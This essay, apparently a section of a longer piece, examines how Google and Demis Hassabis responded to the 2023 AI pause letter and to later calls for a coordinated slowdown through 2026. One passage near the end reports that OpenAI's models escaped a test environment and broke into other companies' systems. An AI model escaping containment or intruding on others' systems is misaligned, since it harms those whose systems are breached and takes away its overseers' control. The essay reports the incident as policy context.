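Aguirre was unimpressed. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), he called the White House commitments "not nearly up to the task".

Google could also point to its safety work on Gemini. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that the company had studied whether the model could help with cyberattacks, persuade people or act autonomously, and that it was working with outside experts to find problems its own tests had missed. They also said Google was helping to define best practices and set safety benchmarks through the Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund. They wrote this in December, more than two months after the six months ended, and described the shared standards as still in progress.

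Hassabis's interview with Dwarkesh Patel is more damaging to Google's case. Patel asked whether Google would publish a framework like those of the other two major laboratories, setting out which capabilities would make it stop developing a model or withhold a product until certain safeguards were in place. Hassabis replied that Google already had internal checks, including safety councils chaired by people such as Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and that it was "time for us to talk about that more publicly". So in early 2024 Google had not yet published even its own rules for when to stop. It is hard to believe that it had spent the previous summer adopting shared rules that outsiders could audit, and Google had only made a start on what the institute wanted.

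### What people said when the six months ended

The Future of Life Institute did not claim that anyone had paused. In its press release of 21 September, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), Aguirre said that AI companies were "recklessly rushing" to build more powerful systems. The successes it listed were political: a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, and polls showing that Americans wanted AI to slow down. The institute now wanted governments to register large concentrations of computing power, and to license powerful systems only after developers had proved them safe.

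Some of the signatories were pleased with the attention, but Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the AI industry, saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". He complained that no major technology company had committed to being open about its training data. Google's technical report on Gemini still describes the data only in general terms.

Journalists also concluded that the pause had failed. Axios wrote that the organisers had "lost that battle", although they might be winning a longer one over public opinion. When Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, said to Tegmark that there obviously hadn't been a pause, Tegmark replied that he had never expected an immediate one and that his main aim had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

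This makes the letter more successful by Tegmark's own measure, but it doesn't change what the letter asked Google to do. It also suggests that Google's behaviour surprised the institute's leaders less than one would expect from the letter's wording.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter's organisers had been "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. He was not neutral, since Inflection was also building large models. In November it announced that it had finished training one on 5,000 Nvidia chips.

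These judgements all concerned the whole industry. People made them before Google announced Gemini, so outsiders had no published results for comparing Ultra with GPT-4.

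## What Google's leaders said about pausing

Pichai and Hassabis both declined to support the pause letter. Pichai gave his reasons within days, while Hassabis's fullest explanation appeared in a 2026 book. Both saw little point in Google pausing unless its competitors did too. By September 2026, Hassabis was publicly backing a coordinated slowdown, under somewhat looser conditions than he had set before.

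### What they said in 2023

Pichai discussed the letter on Hard Fork, a technology podcast, on 31 March. He said the concern had merit and the spirit of the letter was "worth being out there", though he did not agree with all the details. Co-host Kevin Roose suggested that he could email his engineers telling them to take a six-month break. Pichai asked what that would mean if other companies carried on, and said there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved".

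The letter had called for a government moratorium as a fallback. Pichai said that only government action could make a pause work, but he didn't ask for it. Mollman reported that Pichai agreed AI needed regulation, but not that it needed a moratorium.

Pichai also mentioned the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where geneticists discussed voluntary rules for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The example is awkward for him because Paul Berg and other leading scientists had asked their colleagues before the conference to suspend some of those experiments, and they largely did so without any law forcing them. However, those scientists had much less money at stake than Google did.

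Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive until 2011, opposed the pause a week later. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023) quoted him as saying that it would "simply benefit China". Schmidt thought people might be understating the dangers of AI, and he worried that companies would rush out products they did not understand. But he expected any government response to be "clumsy" and wanted the industry to agree on its own guardrails first, which is nearly the opposite of what Pichai had said.

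Schmidt's argument about China was fairly weak in the spring of 2023. Prakash's article also mentions that the Chinese company Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March and lost $3 billion in market value when the chatbot disappointed investors. One bad launch is limited evidence about a whole country, but it suggests a six-month pause would have reduced the American lead without ending it.

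At the end of May, Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. Unlike the pause letter, the statement did not ask anyone to stop anything, which made it much easier for the head of a laboratory to sign. Hassabis later said that he had thought about it for a long time and would have liked an extra sentence on the benefits of AI. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all.

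In July, Patel asked Hassabis how he could sign such a warning while Google was trying to win the market. Hassabis called this "a creative tension" and said Google wanted to be both bold and responsible. He didn't think the extreme risk was likely and said AI was "nowhere near" the level at which it might arise.

Earlier in the same interview, Hassabis said nobody knew whether larger versions of existing systems would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of a human, or whether it would take new breakthroughs. His answer was to "push both as hard as possible". He was talking about research strategy, not replying to the letter, but he frankly described Google DeepMind's policy midway through the six months. Half of that policy was the scaling that the letter was meant to stop.

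### Why Hassabis did not sign

Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about Hassabis and DeepMind, gives Hassabis's reasons for not signing the letter. Hassabis told Mallaby that "a six-month moratorium doesn't help". He said that only the signatories would have stopped, that China would not have been among them, and that nobody would have monitored the pause. Computer hardware would also have kept improving in the meantime, so he thought a pause "could actually have made things worse". He gave these reasons in retrospect, and they may not be exactly the ones he had in March 2023.

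The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, so Hassabis's complaint that only signatories would stop does not fit its text. Most signatories had no large model to stop training, and Hassabis could have signed without promising that Google would stop first. His complaint was more reasonable as a prediction, because the other leading laboratories showed no sign of stopping. But Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each helped make that prediction true by refusing to sign.

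On China, Hassabis said that "you need the whole world to pause". That objection applies to a six-month pause only if a Chinese laboratory was close enough to GPT-4 to overtake the American ones in that time, and there was little public sign of one in early 2023. It may be right for a pause of many years.

His question about monitoring is his strongest objection, because the letter left it open. But a big training run is hard to hide. Journalists followed Gemini's progress through anonymous sources for most of 2023, and they would probably have noticed if Google had announced a pause and carried on. Such reporting falls well short of an inspection system, but over six months it might have been enough to expose a flagrant breach.

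Hassabis's argument about hardware applies even if everyone cooperates with a pause. He asked Mallaby to imagine a ten-year moratorium on AI while chips and data centres kept improving. At the end of it, a talented programmer in a garage would have a home computer with the power of a data centre. This is called a hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up during a pause and developers can use it all at once when the pause ends.

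The letter asked for at least six months, and the difference in length matters a great deal. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every d years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t years. Two years is a conventional assumption for d, borrowed from Moore's law, the rule of thumb for how quickly the number of transistors on a chip doubles.

| Assumed doubling time | Gain after six months | Gain after ten years |
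| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 41% | 1,024 times |
| 2 years | 19% | 32 times |
| 3 years | 12% | 10 times |

A 19% gain is tiny beside the estimated jump in compute from PaLM 2 to Gemini Ultra, which was nearly sevenfold.

Even the ten-year story is exaggerated. Computing power per dollar would have to double 12 times before a single chip at the same price could match one of the 4,096-chip SuperPods that Google used for Ultra. That would take 24 years if it doubles every two years. Better algorithms could shorten this, although a moratorium on AI would presumably slow their development too.

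A more serious version of the overhang argument is that companies would have kept buying chips during the six months, increasing their total computing power by more than 19%. When the pause ended, they could have gone straight to a much larger model, skipping intermediate ones from which safety researchers might have learned something. That is a real drawback. However, the companies would have had those chips anyway, so a short pause would at worst have made progress more abrupt, without taking AI further than it would otherwise have gone.

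Hassabis also asked how a moratorium was supposed to advance safety. The letter proposed using the pause to develop shared safety protocols, though six months may not have been enough to write them.

He saw some hope in the existing race because it had "only a few leading actors", who all knew each other. A long moratorium, he said, would leave the world dependent on "random actors" instead. This is a good reason to avoid a ten-year pause, but it makes a short one look more feasible, because a few companies whose leaders know each other are more likely to agree to stop than a large number of strangers.

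Mallaby sides with Hassabis and adds that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superhuman AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, also refused to sign. Yudkowsky agreed that a short pause would achieve little, but he refused because the letter asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down frontier development altogether, so his refusal is weak support for Hassabis's view that a pause might do harm.

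### From a conditional pause to a plan for slowing down

Google came closest to promising to stop on its own at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The UK government announced that 16 companies, including Google, had committed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. The commitment depends on how dangerous a model is, regardless of what rivals do, and covers development as well as release, as the pause letter did. However, the companies were largely free to decide how much risk was too much.

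The campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) later accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the required transparency. The complaint was about what Google disclosed, so it isn't evidence that Google ignored a reason to stop. But without seeing a company's safety tests, outsiders cannot tell whether it has reached the point at which it promised to stop.

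In January 2026 Hassabis said that he would support a pause if every company and every country joined it. On 14 July he made a more detailed proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and that society was not giving itself enough time to deal with the risks. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body for the most advanced models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory organisation for the American securities industry that operates under federal oversight.

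The body would choose benchmarks, and any organisation whose models passed certain thresholds on them would count as a "Frontier Lab". At first, these labs would voluntarily submit new models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. Industry would probably provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

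If the situation became serious enough, the arrangement could extend to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) put this idea at the top of its story, but it is only part of one sentence in the essay. Hassabis did not say what would trigger a slowdown, who would decide, or how anyone would check that a laboratory had complied.

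The plan addresses some of his old objections. The body would have technical staff who might be able to monitor a slowdown, and it would cover every laboratory above the threshold, whether or not its chief executive had signed a letter. The plan is weaker on China. Hassabis wrote that the rules could apply to models from any country, but the main penalty would be exclusion from the American market, which would not stop a Chinese laboratory from training a model for use elsewhere. The essay also offers no solution to the hardware overhang.

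It also leaves the same gap as the pause letter, because the regular tests would come shortly before release, after a company had already trained the model. And because the body would use benchmarks to decide what counts as frontier, a newcomer might not learn that it qualified until training was over.

### The petition and the change of leadership

Two weeks after the essay, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that they did not ask any company to slow down now. Their request was therefore much smaller than the one in 2023.

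The copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July had 1,134 signatures, 191 of them from Google employees. The most senior Google signatories were Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, its head of AI safety and alignment. Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, who had signed the 2023 letter, also signed this one.

Support was still lower at Google than at its rivals. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduced a count in which 1.9% of employees at Google and DeepMind had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 9.8% at Anthropic. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn and some of the Google signatories worked outside DeepMind.

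The bigger difference was among the companies' leaders. Amodei signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the petition, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, which did not list Google as an endorser. Hassabis, Pichai and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, do not appear near the top of the saved list, where the most prominent names are. The AI company SmarterX later named Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, among the signatories. He is not near the top of that early list either, though he may have signed after 28 July.

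On 5 August, Google announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) wrote that this formalised a shift he had already begun from daily management to AGI strategy and science. In a memo to staff, reproduced in part by Euronext, Hassabis said he was changing roles because AGI was close. Pichai wrote that the new role would let Hassabis concentrate on "actively shaping the future of AGI".

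Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and now reports directly to Pichai. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*, Kavukcuoglu called it a pivotal moment "as we double down on our Gemini models". New leaders routinely make such statements, and this one doesn't rule out slowing down later. But Hassabis no longer runs the unit that trains Gemini, so his opinions about pausing are now less useful for predicting what Google will do.

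### A new view or the same condition?

Hassabis went further in September, after Amodei called on the 12th for a coordinated slowdown so that researchers could better understand the risks. Altman and Musk supported Amodei. The Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported that Hassabis wrote on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct".

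Much of this repeats a condition that Google's leaders had set from the start, that Google should not pause alone. In 2023 Pichai wanted governments involved and did not want Google to stop by itself. Hassabis told Mallaby that a pause by only some laboratories was no use, and in 2026 he supported a pause that everybody joined and then a slowdown organised by an official body. All of these statements are consistent with his position in March 2023.

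His view of the hardware overhang seems to have changed. If chips keep improving during a pause, they do so whether one company stops or all of them do, so the overhang is an objection even to the universal pause he said in January he would support. Either he no longer gives the argument much weight or he now thinks the risks of carrying on are greater. The second explanation fits his other statements, since in 2023 he thought dangerous systems were a long way off and by 2026 he expected AGI within a few years.

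The other change concerns China. Hassabis had told Mallaby that a pause needed the whole world, including China. Amodei's plan would limit coordination to democratic countries and use tighter controls on chip exports to hold China back, according to *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), an AFP story in Geo News. China had also become a stronger competitor since 2023, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described Chinese models as closing the gap. If Hassabis accepted the exclusion of China, he had dropped one of his main objections just as it was becoming more persuasive. But he did say that the details needed work, and he may have meant that exclusion among others.

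Neither change is an offer by Google to stop first. AFP reported that none of the leading companies was willing to ease off alone, because the competition was so fierce and so much investment was at stake. That summer, however, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems, and Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The pause was a response to an emergency and may have been brief, but it shows that a leading laboratory can interrupt its training without waiting for the others.

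Hassabis's essay contributed to the push for a coordinated slowdown, and he published it a week before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, when the idea was less popular. Google as a company had done less. By mid-September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let independent observers check their safety work from the inside, and AFP did not mention a similar step by Google. The American government was not helping, as President Trump had just dismissed the industry's warnings as "negative forces". When AFP asked Google, Anthropic and OpenAI whether they were discussing a slowdown with one another, none immediately replied.
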